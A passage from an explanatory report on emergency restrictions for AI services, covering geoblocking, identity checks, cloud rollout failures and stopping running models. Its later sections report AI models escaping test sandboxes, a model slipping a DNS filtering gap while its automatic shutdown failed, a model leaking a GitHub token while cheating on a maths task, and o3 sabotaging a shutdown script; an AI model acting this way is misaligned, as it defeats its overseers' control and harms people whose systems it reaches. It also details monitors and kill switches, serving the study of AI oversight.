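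The same authority had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, which offer apps based on the country of a user's account. People who had installed the app could still use it, and the website kept working for at least some time after the order. Checking whether users were in Italy was as easy as in 2023, but DeepSeek was unwilling to do it. It had also released its model's weights, so other companies could offer the model in Italy without its help.

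The restrictions on Grok in January 2026 were based on both location and type of content. Users of X had been asking xAI's chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, and would geoblock the generation of such images wherever they were illegal.

X could easily estimate the user's country, but it had more trouble recognising the content and applying the block everywhere people could use the model. Journalists soon found that Grok's separate app still produced such pictures. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month.

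Geoblocking was also a poor fit for this harm. It would not stop a man in a country without such a law from making a sexual picture of a woman in London, and the image could reach her colleagues within minutes. Preventing that would require the same restriction everywhere, which would also be simpler to test.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it doesn't offer its services, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. A request doesn't show who owns the customer, but a developer can check ownership when a company signs up and store the result with the account.

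The check can still require judgement. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives 36%, which is under the limit, yet the Chinese company controls both firms. Since Anthropic's stated concern was control, the Singapore firm should probably count as barred.

Ownership rules work best on companies that are honest about who they are. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. The companies got access partly through resellers that hid their customers' identities. Catching customers like these requires monitoring accounts after sign-up as well as checking them at sign-up.

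### Collecting identity in advance

Anthropic could have applied the June order more narrowly if it had already known every user's citizenship and immigration status. The shutdown did enough damage to make collecting that information tempting. Legion called its losses "existential", and European politicians demanded AI that the US government couldn't switch off. In an August letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, although other news may have contributed.

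But checking everybody also reduces access. Suppose a service has 100 million users and loses the 5% who can't or won't prove their identity. Over a year, those 5 million people lose about 1.8 billion days of access. A 19-day shutdown for everyone would remove 1.9 billion days, but the checks would prevent only part of that loss, because during an order like the one in June only permitted users could keep their access. If a quarter of users are permitted and 95% of them have passed the check, the checks would save about 450 million days. The service would need roughly four such orders a year before universal checks preserved more access than they removed.

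These figures are invented, give equal weight to a hospital's security team and someone writing a birthday poem, and leave out privacy. Copies of passports are valuable to thieves, and in October 2025 Discord said that a breach at a supplier might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users. Some people are also more likely than others to be among the 5% who fail such checks. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have good reasons to avoid giving theirs to an American company.

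Anthropic's current checks are much more limited. Its privacy policy of July 2026 lets it ask for identity documents and selfies, but a spokesperson said this would affect only a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged (The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*). The change doesn't cover business plans or the developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). The policy's text, which ConductAtlas reproduces, gives its publication date as 8 June, four days before the export order arrived. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) nevertheless presumes that Anthropic made the change to comply with the order.

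Optional checks would be a better compromise. A hospital or security company that can't tolerate an interruption could verify its staff in advance, while everyone else accepted the risk of temporarily losing the newest model. An outside verifier could inspect the documents and tell the developer only whether each person is cleared and until when, so the developer wouldn't need to keep the documents. This would help only if the government agreed beforehand to accept such checks, because no developer will risk criminal penalties by relying on a customer's word.

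The senators also asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allies and foreign employees who pose no threat. Developers could help by giving regulators a list of the conditions they can apply within an hour, such as the country of the connection, the type of account or a named organisation, with the error rate of each. An official drafting an urgent order could then choose a condition that the company can check.

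## What cloud operators' experience shows about rapid changes

A developer that promises a regulator a change within an hour must update every machine in that time without breaking the service. AI companies have published little about how well they do this. Cloud operators and their customers have a longer record, including surveys of how slowly most organisations apply security fixes and detailed reports of what went wrong when operators changed everything at once.

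### One rule in thousands of accounts

Companies often divide their cloud systems into accounts, typically one for each application, so that a break-in or mistake in one doesn't spread to the others. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, studied more than 600 organisations that use Amazon's cloud. Its *State of AWS Security* (2022) found that at least 41% had more than one account, and a few had several thousand.

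A compliance team can't ask thousands of account owners to change a setting by hand, so it uses preventive controls to block actions that would break a rule, detective controls to find violations, and corrective controls to fix them.

A server rented from Amazon can request temporary passwords to other parts of the cloud from a local service, the Instance Metadata Service. In the original version, one simple web request was enough to get them, so an attacker who tricked a web application into making that request could steal the passwords. Attackers used this technique against the bank Capital One. In 2019 Amazon released version 2, IMDSv2, which requires a program to get a session token first. But many servers still accept both versions, and they remain vulnerable until someone sets them to refuse version 1.

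- Preventive: an organisation-wide policy refuses to launch any server that doesn't enforce version 2, in every account at once.
- Detective: an automatic check reads the setting on each server. The one in Datadog's *EC2 instances should enforce IMDSv2* also confirms that the change has taken effect and isn't still pending.
- Corrective: a script lists the servers where version 2 is optional and changes them while they run, using commands like those in Datadog's *EC2 instance without IMDSv2 enforced*.

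Detective checks have to run continuously because real settings gradually depart from the intended ones, a problem called drift. Amazon also lets customers make version 2 the default for new servers, but Datadog's *EC2 setting 'IMDS Defaults' should enforce IMDSv2 by default* warns that this default applies to one account in one region and that people can override it during or after a launch. A company with 2,000 accounts in five regions would have 10,000 such defaults to maintain. If all of them started out correct and staff changed 0.5% each month, 50 would be wrong after the first month.

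The recruiting employer could use the same controls to ensure that all AI requests pass through its gateway. A policy would stop staff from creating keys for model services, a daily search would look for applications that call a model directly, and a script would revoke their keys. The policy matters because any developer with a key can bypass the gateway, and keys are often created by default. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's Azure automatically creates permanent keys for its AI services, and that 97% of the organisations using those services leave this default unchanged.

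Few companies use organisation-wide policies as much as they could. In the same survey, 96% of organisations used Amazon's system for managing accounts together, which makes such policies possible. 55% restricted access to their data to trusted accounts or networks, but only 2.3% set this restriction through the main type of organisation-wide policy, while 47% set it separately for individual storage areas. Some may have good reason to be cautious, since a mistake in an organisation-wide policy affects every account at once.

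### How long organisations take to fix a known danger

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists software flaws once it has proof that attackers are using them. Since November 2021, CISA's binding directive *BOD 22-01* has required federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline. The directive states that attackers have used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, but that they exploit 42% of those on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

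Most organisations are much slower. The telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches covered about 13,000 organisations, which had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports that the organisations also had more listed flaws to fix than the year before, so they may have worked harder and still fallen behind.

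Much of the evidence came from Qualys, a security company that gave Verizon more than a billion anonymised records over four annual reports (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Qualys sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits from alarming results. But organisations that don't scan their systems are probably slower to fix flaws than those in its records. The work of fixing flaws has also grown since. Datadog's 2026 survey found that the median cloud application had 4 serious flaws in February and 16 in November, after AI models had become good at finding them.

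Deadlines seem to help. In the years after the directive, the number of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, according to CISA figures reported by SecurityWeek. It fell by 31% at local governments and critical infrastructure operators, which the directive doesn't bind. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups also differ in money and staff, and CISA was evaluating its own programme.

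In June 2026 CISA issued a new directive that ranks flaws by risk, so that agencies can fix the worst ones quickly and postpone others. According to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026), agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it is on a publicly exposed system, attackers are already using it, and they can exploit it automatically and take full control of the system. Agencies have 180 days to prepare, until 7 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether they can meet the three-day deadline. CISA (2026) also requires them to identify and tag every publicly exposed system, so they face the same inventory problem that Pentagon contractors had with Claude. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix.

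Three days is still a long time in an emergency, and CISA has sometimes told agencies to disconnect a product instead of fixing it. Its emergency directive of 13 December 2020 ordered them to disconnect or power down affected versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network management program that hackers had compromised, and to report back by noon the next day. Agencies could comply without waiting for a corrected version.

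These figures are most relevant to AI models with downloadable weights, because each holder of a copy would have to install a safer version itself, much as Verizon's 13,000 organisations had to with their software. Six weeks would be a reasonable first guess at the median time that cooperative holders would take.

### What a changed default can do

Customers were slow to adopt version 2 of the metadata service while it was optional. Datadog found that only 7% of servers enforced it three years after its release, 21% in 2023, and 32% in 2024. The share was about half in 2025, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025).

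Much of the increase followed Amazon's changes to the defaults. In late 2022 it let the makers of server templates turn enforcement on in advance, and did so in its own popular template, Amazon Linux 2023. In March 2024 it added the regional default for new servers. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found enforcement on 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks but on only 10% of those more than a year old.

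Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. In 2024, 70% of servers had used only version 2 for two weeks. These included the 32% that enforced it, because those servers refuse version 1. The owners of the other 38% had done the hard part, switching their software to version 2, but had not turned on enforcement. Doing so would have had no apparent effect, although two weeks of data could miss a program that runs once a month and still uses version 1.

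The surveys cover only Datadog's customers, and the company acknowledges that this biases its results. The sample also grew from about 600 organisations to thousands, so some of the change between years may come from differences in which organisations were included. The gap between new and old servers is better evidence for the effect of defaults, since it comes from a single survey.

A new default spreads only as fast as old systems are replaced. Suppose the employer has 200 AI applications, replaces 5% of them each month, and makes stricter logging the default for new ones. After a year, 54% of the original applications (0.95¹²) still have the old setting. The employer might accept that delay for a law with two years' notice, but in an emergency it needs a corrective control that changes running applications.

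### Four outages in 2025

The operators of the largest cloud networks can change a setting worldwide in seconds, so a mistake can spread just as fast. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, published detailed reports on four outages caused by such mistakes. The times below are measured from when customers first had trouble.

| Outage | What spread | Main recovery | Full recovery |
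|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June | A policy record with blank fields | Under way after 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one region |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October | Incompatible customer settings | Gradual | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | An oversized settings file | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December | An order to switch off a test tool | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

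The Google service that failed, Service Control, does much the same job as the policy engines that companies put in front of AI models. It checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May engineers added a quota check and released it region by region. Nothing went wrong, because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. On 12 June somebody added such a policy with some fields blank. Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

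According to Google's report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built the new check with a "red button" to turn it off. The button was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40 minutes. In some of the larger regions, the restarting servers then all read the same database at once and overloaded it. Google could have avoided this by making each server wait a random, increasing time before each retry. Willison (2025) quotes Google's admission that the new code also had no feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on for a few projects first.

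Azure Front Door carries web traffic to Microsoft's own services and its customers' sites. InfoQ (2025) reports that its failure disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of websites. A sequence of changes, handled by two versions of the control plane, had produced settings that the servers couldn't process safely. Microsoft released the settings in stages and checked the servers' health at each stage, but all the checks passed because the servers crashed only during a cleanup task that ran later. The bad settings reached the whole network and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for recovery. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that servers then had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about 4.5 hours.

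Cloudflare's November outage began with a routine change to database permissions. The change caused a file used to recognise bots to more than double in size, making it too large for Cloudflare's software to load. The system produced a new copy every five minutes, and at first only some copies were bad, so the network kept failing and recovering, which led engineers to wrongly suspect an attack. An automatic test detected the problem after three minutes, but the team began to concentrate on restoring the old file only after about two hours (Cloudflare, 2025). Once that file had passed a test, deploying it took six minutes.

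In December 2025, Cloudflare gradually released a change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off with an emergency "killswitch" that reached the whole network within a minute. The killswitch had worked before, but nobody had used it on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. Using it on one triggered an error that had been in the code for years, which blocked about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles (Cloudflare, 2025).

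The tool had no effect on customers, so the engineers did not need to turn it off within seconds. They did so anyway, while releasing the urgent protection slowly, apparently because the two changes used different systems.

### Staged rollout and last-known-good settings

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad change by exposing a few users to it first. In a typical system, it works like this:

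1. The control plane sends the change to a small group, such as employees or 1% of traffic.
2. Software compares error rates and response times with limits that the team chose beforehand.
3. If the results are within the limits, the control plane sends the change to a larger group. If they aren't, it restores the previous version without waiting for a person.
4. After the change has reached everyone and passed the last check, the control plane saves it as the last known good version.

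In 2025, Cloudflare released software in stages with automatic rollback, but changes to settings reached 90% of its servers within seconds. After the second outage, Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025) that instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". By spring 2026, it had built a system that applies staged rollout and automatic rollback to settings too. Some services now receive changes first on the machines that handle free customers' traffic.

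That order makes sense for an ordinary update, but an AI developer may want to apply a safety restriction first to any accounts it has flagged as suspicious. The restriction would then immediately cover the people most likely to be dangerous, and would inconvenience few honest users if it turned out to be faulty.

Azure Front Door's failure shows that staging catches only faults that appear during the wait at each stage. Microsoft has since changed its servers to complete all the processing before reporting success, and it says that such faults now show up within 10 seconds at each stage. It has also added a separate process to each server, called the Food Taster, which loads new settings before the processes that handle customers' traffic do and can crash without customers noticing.

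Staging also works only if people can't skip it. On 9 October, three weeks before the larger outage, Microsoft's protection system blocked a bad change. Engineers then bypassed it during a manual cleanup and caused an outage, mainly in Europe and Africa.

Last-known-good settings need protection. If a system keeps only one saved copy, settings with a delayed fault can overwrite it, as happened at Azure. Microsoft's engineers can now return to any earlier copy, and some of the company's critical services can run on a separate set of servers with day-old settings. Those settings are very likely to work, but they would lack any safety restriction added since they were saved. This is another reason to store urgent restrictions separately from the settings that a rollback restores.

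Saved settings can restore service before anyone understands the fault. During an incident on 30 September 2026, affected Azure network gateways automatically reconnected with their last known good settings. More than an hour later, engineers identified a recent performance change as the problem and decided to undo it. They then tried the rollback in one region and checked the results, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

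### Deciding how long to wait

As a precaution after its October outages, Microsoft increased the time for a customer's change to reach all of Azure Front Door from between 5 and 10 minutes to about 45. It planned to shorten this again once the Food Taster and other protections were running. A 45-minute delay hardly matters for an ordinary website, but it could matter a great deal for a restriction on a model that is helping someone attack a hospital.

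A rough calculation can help operators choose between a staged and an instant release. Suppose a restriction goes to 1% of traffic, then 10%, 50% and 100%, with 15 minutes between stages. It reaches everyone after 45 minutes, and the average user after about 36. If it breaks the service, the operator notices during the first stage, so 1% of users lose the service for 15 minutes. An instant release that broke the service would cut off everyone for perhaps an hour.

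Let p be the chance that the restriction breaks the service, a the harm from a minute of total outage, and b the harm from a minute in which the danger continues unrestricted. An instant release has an expected cost of 60pa. Staging costs about 36b for the delay, plus 0.15pa for the small outage. Staging is therefore better if

36b < 59.85pa

If one change in 100 breaks the service, staging is better as long as a minute of danger does less than about a sixtieth as much harm as a minute of outage. The employer's Colorado rule would probably meet this condition, but a serious jailbreak would not.

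The operator could also compromise by trying the restriction on 1% of traffic for five minutes and then sending it everywhere, for an average delay of about five minutes. This is better than an instant release if a minute of danger does less than about an eighth as much harm as a minute of outage. A five-minute trial would probably have caught the Google fault and Cloudflare's December fault, since both caused errors almost immediately. It could have missed Cloudflare's November fault if the trial had happened to use a good copy of the file, and it would have missed Azure's if the cleanup ran after the trial ended.

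Nobody outside these companies knows p. The four outages are failures picked from a huge number of changes, most of which caused no trouble. But an operator can reduce p by testing a restriction before an emergency. If only one change in 1,000 breaks the service, an instant release is better than the five-minute trial whenever a minute of danger does more than about 1/80 as much harm as a minute of outage. Testing in advance therefore lets an operator act immediately in many more emergencies.

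### Failing open, closed or stale

Operators also have to decide what happens to requests when a check breaks. When Service Control crashed, it in effect failed closed, because requests it couldn't check got errors. Google now plans to divide it into separate parts and have it fail open, letting requests through when a part fails. That seems sensible for quotas, where at worst some customers use too much for an hour. Failing open would be bad for authorisation, which Service Control also checks, so separating the parts matters as much as the choice to fail open.

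Cloudflare's systems now try to keep running on the last good settings, which the company calls failing "stale". If there are none, they fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. Cloudflare chose to have the bot detector fail open, because a website with a few extra bots is more useful than one that nobody can reach.

AI operators can't simply copy these choices. A cloud company's main job is to deliver traffic, but a safety classifier exists to stop some of it. The recruiting employer and its model supplier might choose like this:

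| Check that has failed | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending limit | Fail open | The employer can settle a small overspend later |
| Rule on who may see health data | Fail closed | The employer can't undo a disclosure |
| Colorado review rule | Use the last good version | Yesterday's rule is probably still right |
| Classifier for cyberattacks | Send requests to a weaker model | Most users keep a service, and the strong model stays protected |

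Attackers are another reason not to fail open. If they learn that a classifier lets requests through when overloaded, they will try to overload it. The weaker model in the last row removes most of that incentive if it has enough capacity for the sudden extra traffic.

### Small switches, tested in advance

Operators can best reconcile speed with caution by preparing a few emergency switches, each of which does one small thing, and testing them in advance. In an emergency, they then send a single instruction to software already in place. Halting a whole AI system is a larger job with its own difficulties.

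Google's red button was a good switch because engineers had built it together with the new check and it turned off only that check. Cloudflare's killswitch was more general, and engineers followed its written procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". The procedure couldn't help because the fault lay in a combination that nobody had tried.

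Cloudflare could have found the bug by testing the killswitch with each action a rule can take, on each version of its proxy, the software that handles web requests. Its report mentions four actions (block, log, skip and execute), and the company was running two versions of the proxy, so this would have taken eight tests. The test of "execute" on the older version would have failed, as long as the tests used realistic customer settings.

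A test also has to turn the switch on. Google completed a regional rollout of its new quota check without the check ever running, and a team could make the same mistake by installing an emergency switch everywhere and leaving it off. The employer could turn on its "stop all rankings" switch for 1% of requests for ten minutes each month, confirm that rankings stop and other work continues, then turn it off and confirm that rankings return.

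People must also be able to reach the switch. Cloudflare uses its own products to protect its internal tools, and in both outages its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. The company later created backup access to 18 important services, and Cloudflare says more than 200 people practised using it on 7 April 2026. Google had a related problem in June, when its public status page failed along with the services it reports on, and the first notice came about an hour late.

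Customers can also lose the ability to change their settings. During Cloudflare's November outage, many couldn't log in because the login page depended on a product that had failed. Microsoft stopped accepting changes to Azure Front Door from 29 October to 5 November while it added protections. IsDown's *Information* (2025), which copies a notice from that week, shows that the freeze covered creating, updating and deleting settings, even though traffic was flowing normally again. During the freeze, a company that used Front Door to block an AI service in one country would have needed another enforcement point, such as a check in the application itself, to block it in a second country.

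### Faults that set off no alarm

AI gateways and control planes are ordinary software, so cloud operators' lessons about crashes apply to them directly. The comparison is much weaker for faults in a model's behaviour, because automatic rollback depends on signals such as error codes and slow responses, and a model that gives bad advice may produce neither.

During Cloudflare's November outage, the oversized file caused obvious errors on the newer version of its proxy. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which marked them all as likely bots. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away real people, and no error code revealed it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a larger case of this kind of hidden failure. It passed its trial because users liked it.

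An operator can add checks on behaviour to each stage, but rare faults take time to detect. Suppose a new restriction makes a model give harmful advice in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and the operator uses a second model to grade the answers. The grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In a trial with 10,000 requests, it would flag about 100 good answers and 10 harmful ones. The number of false flags varies by about 10 between trials by chance alone, so the operator couldn't tell whether anything had changed.

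With 90,000 requests, the fault would add 90 flags to the usual 900, and chance variation would be about 30. That is a fairly clear signal, but the trial needs nine times as many requests. If 10,000 requests take five minutes, the operator has to wait 45 minutes, a delay the short trial was meant to avoid.

A fixed set of test questions finds problems faster, because the team can include many of the situations in which a model is likely to go wrong instead of waiting for users to run into them. Engineers could put 500 questions to the changed system within a few minutes at the first stage. The questions would still miss bad behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, so somebody should read users' complaints and a sample of real answers for the first few days after an emergency change.

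## Stopping a running system in an emergency

An operator who discovers dangerous behaviour that no test predicted may have no narrow fix ready. A cruder option is to stop all or part of the system and investigate afterwards. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early, detailed account of how AI developers could do this. Much of its plan comes from cybersecurity, where teams have long kept written procedures for responding to attacks.

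### From limiting one user to switching everything off

A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model after releasing it. The 2023 proposal sorts them into five groups, and developers have since used most of these in practice:

| Group | Examples from the proposal | Later practice |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some people, or admit only approved ones | Mythos 5 returned in June 2026 for listed institutions only |
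| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Companies cap usage routinely, mainly to manage demand |
| Capabilities | Filter answers; limit how far a model can act alone | Fable 5's classifiers divert flagged requests |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses; remove tools | In July 2026 OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

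Developers can combine these measures. In one hypothetical scenario in the proposal, a company raises its cap on prompts, which lets users build agents that run almost continuously. Some of these agents start a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the culprits.

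In a second scenario, attackers use a leaked model to get past another model's filters faster than that model's developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected but cuts off everyone, because the attackers could break into the approved accounts. An allowlist is therefore a good way to reduce the harm of a shutdown only if the accounts on it are secure.

The plan has four stages:

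1. Preparation: the developer decides which events should trigger a restriction and who may order one. It agrees on fallbacks with customers and writes its right to restrict the service into their contracts.
2. Monitoring: staff test the released model regularly, watch its traffic, follow reports from users and the press, and separate real incidents from false alarms.
3. Execution: they alert the authorities and other affected companies, apply the restriction and move customers to their fallbacks.
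4. Recovery: they repair and retest the model, restore the service and work out what went wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues left out models with downloadable weights, for which they considered such restrictions largely unenforceable.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI published several accounts of how it stops its own models. They mainly concern training and internal research, so they are only indirect evidence about the services customers use.

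OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused its staff's access, added safeguards and then restored limited access. One safeguard is a monitor that reviews everything the model has done in a session and can pause it mid-task. OpenAI says the user can let the model continue after a false alarm, so a mistaken stop causes little disruption.

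In a more serious case the same month, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, an environment built to isolate them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI immediately stopped the research runs that could execute code or use the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

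On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run remained on hold. The document also explains how OpenAI now handles alarms:

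1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces.
2. Automated investigators examine anything suspicious, including the model's reasoning and its use of tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

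The last step makes stopping the default when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real. Suppose 1 unresolved alarm in 20 is real, a pause wastes $20,000 of computing, and an uninterrupted attack does $1 million of damage. Each pause then prevents $50,000 of damage on average, which is more than it costs. The rule would be harder to justify if a pause also interrupted a service with millions of users, because that could easily cost far more than $50,000.

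Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors.

The arrangements partly failed on 20 September, when a research model used a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch*. But the automatic shutdown didn't happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

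Nearly nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after a person had seen the alert. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff also took five times as long as OpenAI's rule allows. They may have assumed the automatic stop had worked. A stop needs to be confirmed like any other urgent change, for example by checking that the job has produced nothing new since the order to stop.

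OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, and it abandoned the run in question. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. ChatGPT and the public API kept running normally, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. Anthropic had argued in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but 北京商报 reports that Anthropic also suspended non-essential training after its models escaped from test environments.

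### A central stop within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI announced a central system that can stop any model job in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop, and that when the job next requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

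This kind of stop works without the model's cooperation. That matters because in tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check with Control Room before every request. If 1,000 jobs each request output once a second, Control Room would have to handle 1,000 checks a second without a cache, but only about 29 if each permission stays valid for 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. An employer could build the same control into its own gateway, where the longest delay would be the lifetime of a cached permission.

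Control Room already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research. If it fails or somebody tampers with it, the jobs it covers stop until it recovers. Failing closed is reasonable for research, since a false stop mostly wastes researchers' time, but a public service built the same way would go down for everybody whenever its stop system had a fault.

Under OpenAI's targets, the alert could take 30 minutes and the human decision another 30, so eliminating Control Room's 35 seconds would shorten the slowest response by only about 1%.

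The figure does not apply to ChatGPT either. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's services for customers run on a more centralised system with separate arrangements for taking models down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. OpenAI's incident response plan for released models has steps much like those proposed in 2023, including reports to the authorities, but its published description gives no time limit for containing an incident.

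### What a halt leaves unfinished

Refusing an agent's next request prevents it from choosing new actions, but doesn't undo the actions it has already taken or stop programs it has started. An agent that acts every five seconds can take seven more actions in 35 seconds and 360 in half an hour.

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with a similar problem, because a reactor's fuel continues to give off heat after the reactor shuts down. The running reactors at Fukushima shut down automatically after the earthquake of March 2011, but three of them melted down after the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems.

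A safe stopping state is one where the system can stay as long as necessary without causing further harm, and from which people can resume or undo the work. Suppose the recruiting employer has an agent that arranges applicants' visits. It reserves a hotel room, pays for it, emails the applicant, and adds the visit to the interviewer's calendar.

| Last step before the halt | What remains | Clean-up |
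|---|---|---|
| Reserve | A reservation that expires by itself | None |
| Pay | A paid room that nobody knows about | Cancel the room and reclaim the money |
| Email | An applicant who expects a visit, and an interviewer who doesn't | A person adds the visit to the calendar |
| Add to calendar | A complete booking | None |

The agent can stop safely only in the states in the first and last rows. Designers can make stopping in the other states less troublesome by recording each step before the agent takes it and preparing an action that reverses it. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) described this approach for databases. Each payment should also carry a unique number, so that if the agent resumes and sends it again, the hotel recognises the repeat and doesn't charge twice. Some steps can't be reversed. One is sending the email, so the agent should do that as late as possible.

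Credentials that still work after a system is stopped are a more dangerous remnant. According to TechSpot, one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. Stopping that model would not have protected the account, because anyone who had copied the token could have used it until somebody revoked it. Agents may also have given credentials to scripts or other agents. Tokens that expire after five minutes limit this problem much better than tokens that last for months.

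If an employer revokes all of an AI agent's access at once, the clean-up can be harder, because the agent can no longer cancel a hotel room it has booked, for example. The employer should create a separate account for a person or a simple program to use when undoing unfinished work. It would be reasonable to ask the stopped agent to clean up after an ordinary server fault, but not if it had been trying to get around its restrictions.

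The employer needs two ways to stop the agent. For a routine fault, the agent finishes its current booking and accepts no more, which might take a few minutes. For a suspected attack, the gateway blocks all output immediately, engineers revoke the credentials, and staff accept that some bookings will need repair. In both cases, the system should save its logs before anything deletes them, because staff need them to find the affected bookings.

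### Harm to people who depend on the service

The first AI shutdowns did little harm because few people relied on the systems. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours for toxic output, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days for making things up. They worry that companies will become less willing to stop a model once other businesses have built it into their products. A shutdown could then break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

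The harm can also last longer than the shutdown. Suppose a hospital receives 600 referrals a day and uses an AI system to sort them by urgency. Without it, staff can sort only 200 a day, so a three-day stop leaves 1,200 unsorted. If the hospital can sort 800 a day once the system returns, it needs another six days to clear the backlog, and some urgent patients could wait more than a week.

A hospital can reduce this harm by agreeing on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, simpler software or extra staff. Staff need to practice using it, because people who haven't sorted referrals by hand for two years will be slow at it. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that for some uses, such as decisions about nuclear weapons, it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to depend on a fallback.

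Withdrawing a model can distress users who have become attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. An operator that must withdraw such a model quickly should at least tell users what has happened and where they can get help.

Developers have reason to hesitate before stopping a model, because they would lose revenue and perhaps customers while less careful competitors kept theirs. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that industry standards, regulation or financial incentives may be necessary to make developers willing to stop.

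### Who may order a stop

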